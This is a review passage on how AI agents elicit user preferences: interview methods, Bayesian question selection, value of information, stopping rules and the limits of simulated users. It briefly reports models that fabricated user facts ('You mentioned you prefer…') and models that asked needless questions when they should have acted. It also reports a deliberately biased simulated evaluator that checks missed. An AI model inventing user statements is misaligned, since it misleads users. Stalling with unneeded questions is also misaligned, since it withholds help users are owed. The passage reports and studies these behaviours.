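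Another problem is that p(correct) rewards exaggeration. If the chance that Ana wants an article is 70 per cent, then on average a model that reports 0.7 will score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a model that reports 1 will score 0.7. A method could therefore gain points by making GPT-4 more confident, without telling it anything new about the user. Li and colleagues also tried a measure that is much less open to this, based on how well the probabilities rank the cases a user accepted above those the user rejected. The general pattern was the same, but the gains were smaller and more variable, especially for open questions, and fewer comparisons reached significance.

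### What the interviews achieved

GATE did best with the articles. All three formats significantly improved on the guesses GPT-4 made without any information about the person. Open questions also did significantly better than written instructions and both methods that had people judge real articles.

In the bread task, the only one about moral views, the interviews again did better than guessing, but not statistically significantly better than written instructions. The task had about 30 people per method, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

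In the email task, open questions beat written instructions, but only the invented example cases significantly beat guessing. Written instructions were a weak baseline because they made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. People could recognise an acceptable address more reliably than they could state the rule for one. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

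Li and colleagues state which differences are significant but show their size only in charts. In the first version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) counted improvements over written instructions in 6 of 10 settings at the end of the five minutes, and in 7 of 10 when measured by area under the curve. It isn't clear what the tenth setting was, since three formats and three tasks make nine. That version also highlighted yes-or-no questions as better than written instructions in every task, while the 2025 version emphasises open questions. The differences are unstable, so which format ranked first is weak guidance for a designer.

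A comparison with a program that always predicts the majority answer would have been useful. Participants' answers had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, a measure of disagreement that equals 1 when a question splits people evenly. A question that splits them about 77 to 23 has the same entropy, and the program would be right on it 77 per cent of the time. GPT-4's guesses without an interview are an easier baseline to beat, because GPT-4 may not predict the majority answer correctly.

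The interviews may also have influenced the judgements they were supposed to predict. Participants could look back at their conversation while judging the test cases. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with what they had said, but couldn't check whether they did. Somebody who has just told a chatbot that politics bores them may turn down a political article to be consistent. People said yes to each case about as often after an interview as after writing instructions. That comparison would show whether interviews made people more or less likely to say yes, but not whether they made each person more consistent with their own earlier answers.

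Participants rated how mentally demanding their method was from 1 to 7. They generally found GATE's interviews no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less so. Judging examples and answering yes-or-no questions were especially easy. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) found a similar benefit when an AI system questioned people to help them write instructions for another model. It had only four participants, whose workload fell from 39.6 to 21.7 on the NASA Task Load Index, the questionnaire from which Li and colleagues took the wording for their ratings.

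People who wrote instructions also overestimated how much they had covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. In the bread task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. This is consistent with Bond's study, in which business students left out more than half of their objectives. A support agent therefore can't rely on users to know when they have told it enough.

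### Newer models

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, a newer model, make predictions from the same transcripts. For articles, open questions still significantly outperformed written instructions and both methods that had users judge real articles, but they fell behind in the email task. One of the two significant advantages of open questions therefore depended on which model made the predictions.

Mixtral, an open model, did about as well as GPT-4 in the article task, both at asking questions and at predicting, but it tended to keep returning to one subject. One user mentioned a love of post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral was still asking about it more than ten questions later. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience for emergencies.

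The closest recent experiment is in Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), which compares two of the methods that GATE was tested against, with no interviewer involved. In the experiment, 267 people chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 similar choices themselves. They didn't know that the researchers would compare these later choices with the AI's predictions, so they had less reason to stay consistent. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 per cent of the later choices from the earlier ones and 71 per cent from the instructions. Two earlier choices were enough for its predictions to be as accurate as those from the instructions. GPT-5.4 produced similar results.

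Participants' own instructions led to worse predictions than their choices did, but instructions an AI wrote in their place did about as well as choices. Words can therefore convey people's preferences, but people have trouble finding the right ones. This matters for GATE because a good interviewer might help them, though the experiment didn't test one, and choices between lotteries are a small part of what people care about. Designers also can't simply let users pick between describing their preferences and demonstrating them. About a quarter of the participants did better with instructions, but when Ellis and Huang had people choose which AI should act for them, they picked the more accurate one about as often as chance.

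More capable models can still ask poor questions. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes GPT-5.2 helping a simulated user find a dress. The model asked 20 questions before looking at what was for sale. The user could answer only some of them, and several were about pockets, which she had already said she didn't want. The model made faster progress once it described particular dresses, because the descriptions made her aware of features she hadn't considered. This is only one conversation with a simulated user, but it suggests that concrete examples can show people features they may have preferences about, as well as save them effort.

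### The transcript as a user model

A transcript preserves the qualifications in what people say. One participant in the article task tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked to read about it. Another did not object to stealing bread from a corporation to feed a family, but did object to stealing it to get back at the corporation. Berka's tree cannot represent either remark, and Wolff's logic would need a rule and an exception for each. With a transcript, the designers don't have to decide in advance which concepts matter. They also avoid extraction errors, which is a considerable advantage given how few complete triples the diabetes coach's extractors got right.

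The disadvantage is that a transcript contains what the user said but not what the agent inferred from it. Ana can read her remark about tennis, but she can't see that GPT-4 now gives the article on serving a probability of 0.8, or whether it has inferred that she likes sport in general. If the inference is wrong, she has no entry to correct and can only say more and hope that it helps. GATE also has no confirmation step, so nothing in the interview would alert her to the mistake.

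In one of the email conversations, GPT-4 generated a question about whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ sign, and the user answered "no". The user later accepted "user@domain.edu", which has a period there. GPT-4 had predicted this, but GPT-4o, given the same answer, had predicted a rejection. Li and colleagues call the answer noisy, but it is consistent with the user's later choice if the user meant that a period isn't required. GPT-4o's prediction apparently relied on the other reading, that a period isn't allowed. The user could have clarified this with a one-word reply to a follow-up question such as "So an address without a period is fine too?"

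The example also means that a company can change everybody's user model by upgrading the language model that reads the transcripts, even though the users' words stay the same and nobody sees what has changed. An explicit entry such as "period not required" would leave much less for the new language model to reinterpret.

After months of use, John's transcript would contain his old exercise schedule, his complaint about it, and every remark about the weather. A language model can often work out that a later request replaces an earlier one, but it has to do so again each time it reads the transcript, and may not always reach the same answer. A graph can store that decision once, with its date. A transcript also keeps details that the agent doesn't need. One participant began listing the online forums they visited most, which could reveal much more about them than which articles they would like.

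A designer can combine the two forms. In *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026), a language model holds the conversation, and the answers update an explicit set of preferences that designers can observe and adjust. Tiwari tested this on simulated investors, so we don't yet know whether real users would understand their entries. Users would also have to look at the entries. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI, yet those who had answered questions about their preferences let about half of the faulty recommendations through.

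### Training a model to ask

In the GATE study, GPT-4 asked questions because the researchers prompted it to. Models don't necessarily ask good questions, since much of their training rewards a good answer to a single message, and asking a question doesn't provide that answer. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to train a model to ask better questions.

The method starts with a request, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and a fictional person who makes it. GPT-4 is given the person's profile and writes an ideal reply. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, isn't given the profile, so it writes up to three questions, which another language model answers in the person's place. The researchers run ten such conversations for each pairing of a request and a person, and keep the best one for training. They then repeat the process with the improved model.

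The best conversation is the one that maximises log p(g | t, s), the log probability that the original Mistral model gives to GPT-4's ideal reply g, given the request t and the conversation s. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and the ideal reply is a vegetarian recipe, a conversation in which the model learns that the person doesn't eat meat makes that reply more probable, while a conversation about their favourite films probably doesn't. The reward measures whether a question helped with the task, so nobody has to label good questions by hand.

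After two rounds of training, the model gave replies that GPT-4 rated above the original model's in 72 per cent of cases. The figure fell to 65 and 62 per cent when other models played the users. No real people took part. Language models generated the fictional people and their answers, and GPT-4 wrote the ideal replies and judged the results.

Better questions explain only part of the improvement. When the original model wrote its replies using the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57 per cent of the comparisons, and with conversations from the third round of training it was back to 50. Much of the benefit must have come from learning to use the answers. The researchers had to train the model to do this, because a model trained on questions alone lost the ability to reply and kept asking questions. Training on GPT-4's ideal replies didn't work either, because they contained facts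 from the profile that had not come up in the conversation, and the model learned to make such facts up.

The ideal replies were also an odd standard. One of the fictional people, Zara, is an astrophysicist who likes sailing and exchanges mysterious letters with a stranger. In its ideal reply about her job interview, GPT-4 tells her to expect unexpected questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". A model can earn a high reward for asking about details like the letters, which are unlikely to help Zara get the job.

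Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a reward that is easier to interpret. They break a detailed description of a photograph into separate facts, such as the colour of a car. They hide between 1 and 15 of these facts and turn the rest into a short request for an image. A simulated user knows the full description but reveals only what the assistant asks about. The assistant then writes its own description, and a judging model checks it for the hidden facts. The reward is the share of hidden facts that the description contains, so an assistant that recovers three of five receives 0.6.

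The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, has 32 conversations for each request, and training favours those that score above the group's average. When it could ask one question per hidden fact, it recovered 27.7 per cent of the facts before training and 78.2 per cent afterwards. When it couldn't ask any questions, training made almost no difference (14.8 per cent before and 13.6 after), so the improvement came from learning to ask questions rather than from better guessing.

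The researchers then tested the assistant in a preregistered study with 76 participants. Each completed six rounds, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. In each round, they looked at a picture, wrote a request meant to reproduce it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
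| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words of dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The trained assistant learned more from fewer answers when talking to real people, although it had been trained only with simulated ones. But its questions and the replies were longer, so participants read and wrote more in total. It isn't clear that they found the conversation less tiring, because Pranav M R and colleagues did not measure this.

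The gains in similarity are hard to judge. The researchers measured similarity by comparing numerical summaries of the descriptions and images, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The trained assistant's gains were about twice as large as those of its untrained version, but a difference of 0.007 between two images may be too small to notice, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they were happier with the result. They also compared the trained assistant only with its untrained version, so the study doesn't show whether it asks better questions than a leading model of 2026 would without special training.

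The bigger difference from a support agent is that the participants had the answer in front of them and could look when the assistant asked about the colour of the car. John can't look up whether he would rather swim or cycle next month, and he may not have decided. An assistant that is rewarded for recovering hidden facts will learn to assume its user already knows them. *Beyond expert users* argues that agents should also help people construct their preferences, and a reward for that would need a standard other than a complete description written beforehand.

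Training did not teach the assistant when to stop asking questions, a problem Chen's dissertation also leaves open. When the assistant could decide how many questions to ask the simulated users, it usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden facts. The researchers also trained a version on simulated users who might lose patience at any moment, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, this version did slightly worse than the one trained on patient users. In the study with people, the participants decided when to stop, and the researchers suspect they did so once they felt they had said enough. If so, a simulated user who loses patience at random is a poor model of them.

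## Choosing the next question by calculating what the answer would reveal

In the GATE study, GPT-4 tried to ask informative questions without calculating how much it would learn from the answers. An agent can calculate this if it has probabilities for the user's possible preferences and for the answers that people with each preference would give.

Suppose a traveller called Marek has just started using a navigation aid. He puts either safety or speed first, and the aid's starting estimate, or prior, gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The aid could ask question A, whether he would walk ten minutes further to avoid a busy crossing. Of the people who put safety first, 90 per cent say yes, compared with 10 per cent of those who put speed first. Or it could ask question B, whether he prefers to travel outside the rush hour. Of the people who put safety first, 60 per cent say yes, compared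 with 40 per cent of those who put speed first.

If the aid asks A and Marek says yes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that he puts safety first:

P(safety | yes) = P(yes | safety) × P(safety) / P(yes) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9

The aid has to choose a question before it receives the answer, so it averages over the possible answers. It measures its uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer.

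| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "safety first" after yes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of "safety first" after no | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Entropy after either answer | 0.47 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |

The aid should therefore ask about the crossing to learn about Marek's priorities. A particular answer can still leave it less certain than before. If he says yes to A and then no to an equally informative question, the probability falls from 0.9 back to 0.5. But on average over all possible answers, a question never makes the aid less certain.

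### Learning from other users first

The percentages for Marek are invented, but a real agent would have to estimate them. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates such percentages from other users. Its system, CAPE, finds out how a person wants an AI assistant to explain something. For example, a physiotherapist who asks about lower back pain may want anatomical detail and evidence, while a patient may want simple advice.

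For each problem, CAPE uses 15 criteria, such as a conversational tone, humour or formal definitions. Users rate a criterion from 1 to 5 or say they have no strong preference. Most users care about only two to four criteria, so an agent that asks about one at a time will often ask about something that doesn't matter to them.

CAPE gets around this by learning which preferences go together. Before a new user arrives, it fits a regression for each criterion, v = β·z + ε, to the complete profiles of many other users. In this equation, v is the user's rating of the criterion, z lists which of the other 14 criteria the user has rated and how, β contains the learned weights, and ε is random error. The regression gives a predicted rating and its uncertainty. The whole system has about 12,000 parameters, while the language models it was compared with have 8 billion.

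Each new answer goes into z and changes the predictions for all the other criteria. In one example, two users want to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving, and CAPE asks both to rate a conversational tone. One rates it 5, so CAPE asks about humour next. The other rates it 1, so CAPE asks about formal definitions, because people who dislike a casual tone often want them.

Bose and colleagues also tried a version that is closer to the calculation for Marek. It assumes that there are several types of user and applies Bayes' rule after each answer:

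P(type | all answers) ∝ P(latest answer | type) × P(type | earlier answers)

The regressions consistently did better, and the main results come from them. Their weights were learned with Bayesian methods, but a new user's answers are only inputs to the fitted regressions.

CAPE can choose a question by estimating how much each answer would reduce its uncertainty about the other criteria, which is the regression's form of information gain. It can also use a simpler rule and ask about the criterion whose rating is hardest to predict, but that rating may reveal nothing about the user's other preferences. The researchers also tried adding some randomness to each rule, and used the rule that worked best in each of the four subject areas, which was information gain in only one.

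### What five questions added

The test used 100 problems in each area and 50 simulated users per problem, and CAPE could ask each user five questions. GPT-4.1 then wrote an explanation based on the predicted preferences and judged how well the explanation suited the user. In the table, an explanation written without any information about the user scores 0, and one written from the complete profile scores 100.

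| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Llama trained for general interactivity | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Llama trained on the final score | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| No questions, average preferences | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

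The paper's abstract compares CAPE's score of 80.8 with the 68.5 scored by the model trained with reinforcement learning. A program that asks nothing and gives everyone what users want on average scores 75.5. Even after asking questions, the trained model scored lower than this program in three of the four areas. CAPE, which asks five questions, scored only about 5 points higher than the program overall.

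The choice of questions mattered even less. When CAPE chose criteria to ask about at random, its explanations scored only 0.01 points lower on the judge's five-point scale than with the best selection rule. The researchers estimate that five carefully chosen questions do as well as six random ones. Without the learned links between preferences, asking more questions barely improved on the average. Most of CAPE's advantage therefore comes from what it infers from each answer.

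The trained model shows why it is hard to learn by trial and error which question to ask next. The single score it received at the end of a conversation didn't show which of its questions had helped. In one medical problem, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions. CAPE changed its next question in 39 to 62 per cent of the cases where two users had answered differently. The result for random questions suggests that this apparent improvement in interviewing contributed little to the score.

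The comparison with prompted models is weak evidence about the language models of 2026, because it used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that had no data on what other users wanted. A fairer comparison would use a current leading model with the population averages in its prompt. However, Bose and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 29 per cent of leading models' attempts to elicit preferences produced a worse match than a generic answer.

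Asking may still be useful, even though average preferences score highly. The table averages over users, most of whom are fairly close to the average. Someone with unusual wishes has more to gain from a question, and blind travellers, whose needs vary widely, might gain much more than these users did. But a designer who has data on a population should first test how well an agent does without asking anything.

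### Information that would not change the decision

Information gain measures how much the agent would learn about the user, but the agent also has to act on what it learns. Suppose Marek can take a quiet route or a direct one, and each has a score from 0 to 10 for how well it would suit him. Economists call this score a utility.

| | Quiet route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| If he puts safety first | 10 | 2 |
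| If he puts speed first | 6 | 10 |

At even odds, the quiet route has an expected utility of 8 and the direct route 6, so the aid should suggest the quiet one. The direct route becomes better only if the probability of "safety first" falls below one third. A "no" to question B lowers it only to 0.4, so the aid would suggest the quiet route whatever Marek said. B is therefore useless for this decision, even though the aid would learn something about him from the answer.

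The value of information measures this usefulness. It is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best action now. After a "yes" to question A, the quiet route is worth 9.6. After a "no", the direct route is worth 9.2. The average is 9.4, so A's value is 9.4 − 8 = 1.4. B's value is 0. If roadworks closed the direct route, A's value would also be 0, though it would still provide 0.53 bits.

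A question can also be valuable even if the answer provides little information. If 1 per cent of people are allergic to nuts, an agent that suggests recipes can expect at most 0.08 bits from asking whether a user has the allergy. It should ask anyway, because a wrong guess could kill the user.

The same calculation can be done with regret, which is the utility a user loses because the agent did not know enough to recommend the best option. If Marek puts speed first and the aid sends him along the quiet route, his regret is 10 − 6 = 4. His expected regret is 2 before any question and 0.6 after question A. The difference, 1.4, is the value of information of question A.

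Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used these ideas to advise pregnant women on prenatal testing. The available tests for Down's syndrome could cause a miscarriage, so the right decision depended on how a woman felt about each possible outcome, but clinicians recommended testing to all women over 35. Their program starts with a distribution of utilities estimated from other women. Each question asks whether the user would prefer a guaranteed outcome or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the program picks the question with the highest value of information. It stops asking when the expected regret of its recommendation falls below a threshold.

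Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on utilities that an earlier study had elicited from 51 pregnant women. Their model contained 108 outcomes, but with the looser of two thresholds, the program needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst was 0.28. With the stricter threshold, the program needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the worst loss fell to 0.087. A threshold for expected regret limits the average loss, so a woman with unusual preferences can still get bad advice.

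These calculations require a prior. An agent without one can choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, a rule called minimax regret. For Marek, the quiet route has a worst-case regret of 4 and the direct route 8, so the aid would choose the quiet one without knowing how common either priority is. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, look for questions that reduce this worst case quickly. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, extend the approach to products that come in many configurations. Minimax regret suits a coach that has no data on similar users. But if the agent treats answers as firm limits on what the user could want, one mistaken answer can rule out the user's true preferences.

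### Finding an investment through conversation

GUIDE, the system Tiwari tested on simulated investors, measures uncertainty in a way that lies between these two approaches. It keeps 200 weighted guesses about how much the user cares about things like risk. Each guess implies a ranking of the available investment portfolios, and GUIDE favors the question expected to reduce the entropy of these rankings most. It therefore ignores differences between users who would rank the portfolios identically. But it still counts uncertainty about which portfolio comes last, even though that uncertainty doesn't affect the recommendation.

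GUIDE can ask the user to choose between two portfolios, to say whether low fees matter more than high returns, or to confirm a rule such as never exceeding a certain level of risk. It can also use free text. If an investor says "I love volatility", a language model scores what this implies for each dimension, and GUIDE adjusts the weights of its guesses to match. The prior comes from a survey of real investors.

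Tiwari ran 50 conversations with each of five simulated investors, including a cautious retiree and a young risk-taker. Each investor had a hidden utility function, and GUIDE recommended one of 75 portfolios after every turn. After one turn, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL, two earlier systems that also use Bayesian methods to choose questions. After five turns, GUIDE's regret was 0.038, over 90 per cent lower than theirs.

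The difference is partly due to GUIDE using Claude Opus 4.7 while the other two used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Comparisons with reduced versions of GUIDE are more informative. A version that had the survey data and could discover new dimensions, but asked only for choices between two portfolios, started with a regret of 0.279, almost the same as the full system. Versions that lacked the survey data, the discovery of dimensions or both started above 0.44. As with CAPE, much of the advantage came from what the system had before it chose its questions.

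GUIDE also got worse when it kept asking questions. For the retiree and the risk-taker, its regret quickly reached a minimum and then fluctuated, while the version with only one type of question improved more steadily and ended with lower regret. Tiwari's explanation is that a late question can look informative by GUIDE's calculation but disturb estimates that were already good. GUIDE normally stops once the entropy of the rankings has stayed low for several turns, but Tiwari switched this rule off to compare all the systems over 15 turns.

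### When to stop asking

The repeated why-questions in Chen's experiment produced less and less new information, but the chatbot had no way to judge whether another was worth asking. Under the rule in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent takes each question's value of information and subtracts the utility lost by asking it. It then asks the question with the highest result, or acts without asking if no result is above zero. If a question takes time and patience worth half a point of utility to Marek, A is worth asking, because 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9.

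After he answers, the aid repeats the calculation. If he said yes to A and the next question is equally informative, a "no" to that question would bring the probability of "safety first" back to 0.5, where the quiet route is still better. No answer can change the decision, so the aid should stop. If he said no to A, the next question could change the decision, but its value is only 0.36, too little to justify asking it, so the aid should stop in this case too.

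A common alternative is to ask until the agent is, say, 90 per cent confident. Dong and colleagues object that this ignores what is at stake. In their experiments, correctly diagnosing a patient earned ten times the reward of correctly guessing an animal, so an agent should ask more before it commits to a diagnosis. Their rule matched or outperformed the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. However, a language model estimated the probabilities of the possible preferences and answers, and the rule can't correct for bad estimates.

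Looking only one question ahead can make an agent stop too early. If Marek has said yes to A, one more question has no value by itself, but two more answers of "no" would lower the probability to 0.1 and make the direct route better. A plan to ask one question, then a second if the answer is "no", is worth about 0.25 points. That isn't enough to justify the penalty for asking here, but it would be if the penalty were only 0.05 per question.

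*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example in which looking only one question ahead fails. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and the other four are worth about 0.05 each. The agent can offer a safe alternative worth 0.75 or an even chance between any two neighbours. If it learns that the user likes one outcome, it still doesn't know which neighbour the user also likes, so the best gamble is worth 0.725, less than the safe alternative. An agent that looks one question ahead therefore asks nothing, even though a series of questions could identify the right pair, for which the gamble is worth 0.95.

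Boutilier's solution is to plan whole sequences of questions using a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a mathematical model for planning when the true situation, here the user's preferences, is hidden. The plan accounts for the burden of each question and the chance of a wrong answer. The calculation is so demanding that Boutilier had to approximate it, and the program sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

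An agent can also do without probabilities. In Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, the correct next step depends on what would be acceptable under each preference the user might have:

- If one action is acceptable under all of them, the agent should take it.
- If each preference allows some action but no action suits them all, the agent should ask.
- If the requirements can't all be met, the agent should propose relaxing one of them.

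Suppose Marek wants a route without steps that takes under ten minutes, and there isn't one. The aid has to ask whether he would accept twelve minutes, because asking whether he prefers safety or speed would not help.

Li, Lin and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 puzzles about meetings, apartments and similar choices. The right response was to act in half of them and to ask a question or relax a requirement in the other half. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 92.6 per cent of the puzzles, but 303 of its 321 errors were on puzzles where it should have acted. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them where it should have acted. Both models detected missing information but often treated it as necessary when it wasn't.

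In a comparison on half of the puzzles, Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6 to 94.6 per cent when the prompt specified exactly what a response had to contain, and to 97.6 per cent when the model also had to give evidence, such as an acceptable action under each possible preference. A designer could similarly ask a support agent to state, before asking the user a question, what it would do after each answer, and to drop the question if the action is always the same.

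The rule for acting agrees with the value of information, since a question is worthless if one action suits every possible preference. The rule for asking is stricter, because even if the aid were 90 per cent sure that Marek puts safety first, it would have to ask him again, as no route is best for both kinds of traveller. That makes sense in a puzzle with a right answer, but a person would soon tire of an agent that kept asking until it had ruled out every other possibility.

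Sometimes the agent can act and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in the calculation. A language model proposes several readings of a request and simulates the user's reply to a question and to a finished action. The agent asks only if asking has the higher net expected value. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask, and it used about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an agent that always asked. When users could easily correct a mistake, the agent often calculated that asking first had no advantage.

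This is attractive for a coach, which can suggest a swim and see whether John objects instead of interviewing him. But the simulated users corrected mistakes reliably, and people often don't. Some of Berka's participants approved entries they could have corrected, and participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment accepted many faulty recommendations. If the agent takes silence as approval, it will underestimate the value of asking. Relying on corrections is safer when a mistake is obvious and easy to undo, as a badly chosen workout usually is.

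### What simulated users can and cannot show

Researchers tested CAPE, GUIDE and Nguyen-Hien's agent only on simulated users. Calculating regret exactly requires knowing what the user truly wants, and researchers know this for simulated users because they specified it beforehand. They can also repeat a conversation 50 times with the same simulated user, which would be too tedious for a person. Such tests are good for finding errors in a method and comparing versions of it.

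Simulated investors can't show whether real people's preferences have the form that GUIDE assumes. Tiwari's simulated investors have hidden utility functions that add up a weighted score for each feature, and GUIDE assumes the same form. The test therefore shows that GUIDE can recover preferences of this kind. A real investor might refuse to own tobacco shares at any return, which is why GUIDE also has rules. A real investor might also have no settled view on volatility until the market falls.

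Simulated users also tend to be too cooperative. When Bose and colleagues trained a version of their language model with a cooperative simulated user, the model prefaced its questions with false claims such as "You mentioned you prefer auditory repetition". The simulated user had never said this but answered anyway, so nothing in training discouraged the habit. For their main experiments, they used simulated users who gave short answers, volunteered nothing and stayed consistent with their profiles.

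Direct comparisons confirm that simulated users behave differently from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users varied less than the people did. They gave more information at the start, objected less often when things went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for customer-service tasks. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English.

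Checking the simulator first is sensible but may not be enough. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which a simulated user was deliberately made to favour one agent in its feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three sets of checks detected the bias.

None of these comparisons involved eliciting values, where people can make more kinds of mistakes. If one person in five misreads question A and answers at random, the share of safety-first travellers who say yes falls from 90 to 82 per cent, and the question provides 0.32 bits instead of 0.53. An aid that doesn't account for this will be too confident after every answer. Designers who know how common random errors are can allow for them, as Boutilier does. Systematic misunderstandings are worse, because asking more questions doesn't average them out. Berka's participant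 who named fear as a value would probably have given the same misleading answer if asked again.

Fatigue affects users' answers, and it surely makes the tenth question more of a burden than the first. Most of the methods here still use a fixed penalty per question, set by the designer. Chajewska and colleagues point out that the burden also depends on content. People find it hard to choose between options they like about equally, and a second question about the same outcome is easier than a change of subject. Their program's questions mostly avoided close choices, so they should be easier to answer.

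A question can also seem pointless to the person answering it. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues studied preference elicitation with real users and found that users didn't want to spend extra effort where it seemed unnecessary. This is a particular problem for CAPE. If three of its 15 criteria matter to a user, five random questions will cover only one of them on average. Unlike a simulated user, a real one may become annoyed by repeated questions about things they don't care about, even if the answers help CAPE's predictions.

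Settling whether the calculation is worthwhile would take an experiment with people. Researchers could ask one group five questions chosen by information gain, ask a second group five random questions, and ask a third group none. People in the first two groups would then choose between an explanation based on their answers and one based on average preferences, without knowing which was which. The third group would choose between two explanations based on the average, to show how often people prefer one by chance. Chajewska's study comes closest to such a test because it used the preferences of real women, but the program took its answers from their recorded utilities instead of asking them.

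People also change their minds, and a confident agent is unlikely to notice. Suppose Marek has said yes to three questions like A, so the probability that he puts safety first is above 0.998. If he then takes a job with strict hours and starts to put speed first, the aid would need four contrary answers before it suggested the direct route. It wouldn't get them, because it calculates that another question has no value. In Boutilier's model, preferences never change, while Chajewska and colleagues mention changing preferences only as a possible extension. A simple remedy would be to move the probabilities gradually back towards the prior as the answers age, so that asking Marek again eventually becomes worthwhile.

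## Turning answers into written rules and personal definitions

If Marek's navigation aid showed him that it put the probability of "safety first" at 0.998, he could do little more than agree or disagree. A rule such as "avoid busy crossings, even if the walk is longer" is easier to check, and a language model can follow it directly. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that writes such rules after a short conversation. The rules are explicit, like the entries in a knowledge graph, but they are in ordinary language, so nobody has to design a set of relations beforehand.

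### From question to rule to action

CLIPR is for assistants and household robots that must choose between several acceptable actions. If someone asks for a drink with a sandwich, then water, iced tea and coffee would all fulfil the request, but the person may want only one of them.

The designers first give a language model about ten example situations, each with a request and some possible actions, but without the action the user would prefer. These examples show the model typical options, which helps keep its questions relevant. The model looks for differences between the actions, such as temperature or sweetness, that might matter to the user and haven't been discussed. It asks about one, adds the answer to the conversation and looks again. It stops when it judges that it has enough information or reaches the message limit (ten in the main experiments). It then writes a numbered list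 of rules.

This table shows part of a conversation from the researchers' study with people, with the resulting rules.

| CLIPR asks about | The user answers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hot or cold drinks with a meal | "Cold, always." | Always serve drinks cold |
| Which cold drinks | Plain or lightly sweet, and no caffeine after 2 pm | Prefer plain or lightly sweet drinks; avoid caffeine after lunch |
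| Healthy or indulgent snacks | Healthier when possible because of a diet, but likes sweet things, so fruit beats chips | Prefer healthier snacks when both kinds are available |

In a worked example with almost the same rules, the user asks for a drink at three in the afternoon and can have hot coffee, iced tea or cola. The model rejects the coffee as hot and the cola as too sweet, and picks the iced tea with a confidence of 9 out of 10. It describes iced tea as "non-caffeinated style", although ordinary iced tea contains caffeine. A user who read the rules would find nothing wrong with them, because the model made the mistake when applying them.

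CLIPR can revise its rules later. It handles requests in batches and records its accuracy, the share of requests for which it chose what the user preferred. It looks for a problem if the latest batch's accuracy is more than a set number of standard deviations, usually 1.5, below the mean for all batches so far. If a language model then judges that the rules have a gap, CLIPR asks the user a question and may propose new rules. It adopts them only if they would have done at least as well as the current ones on the decisions made since the last revision.

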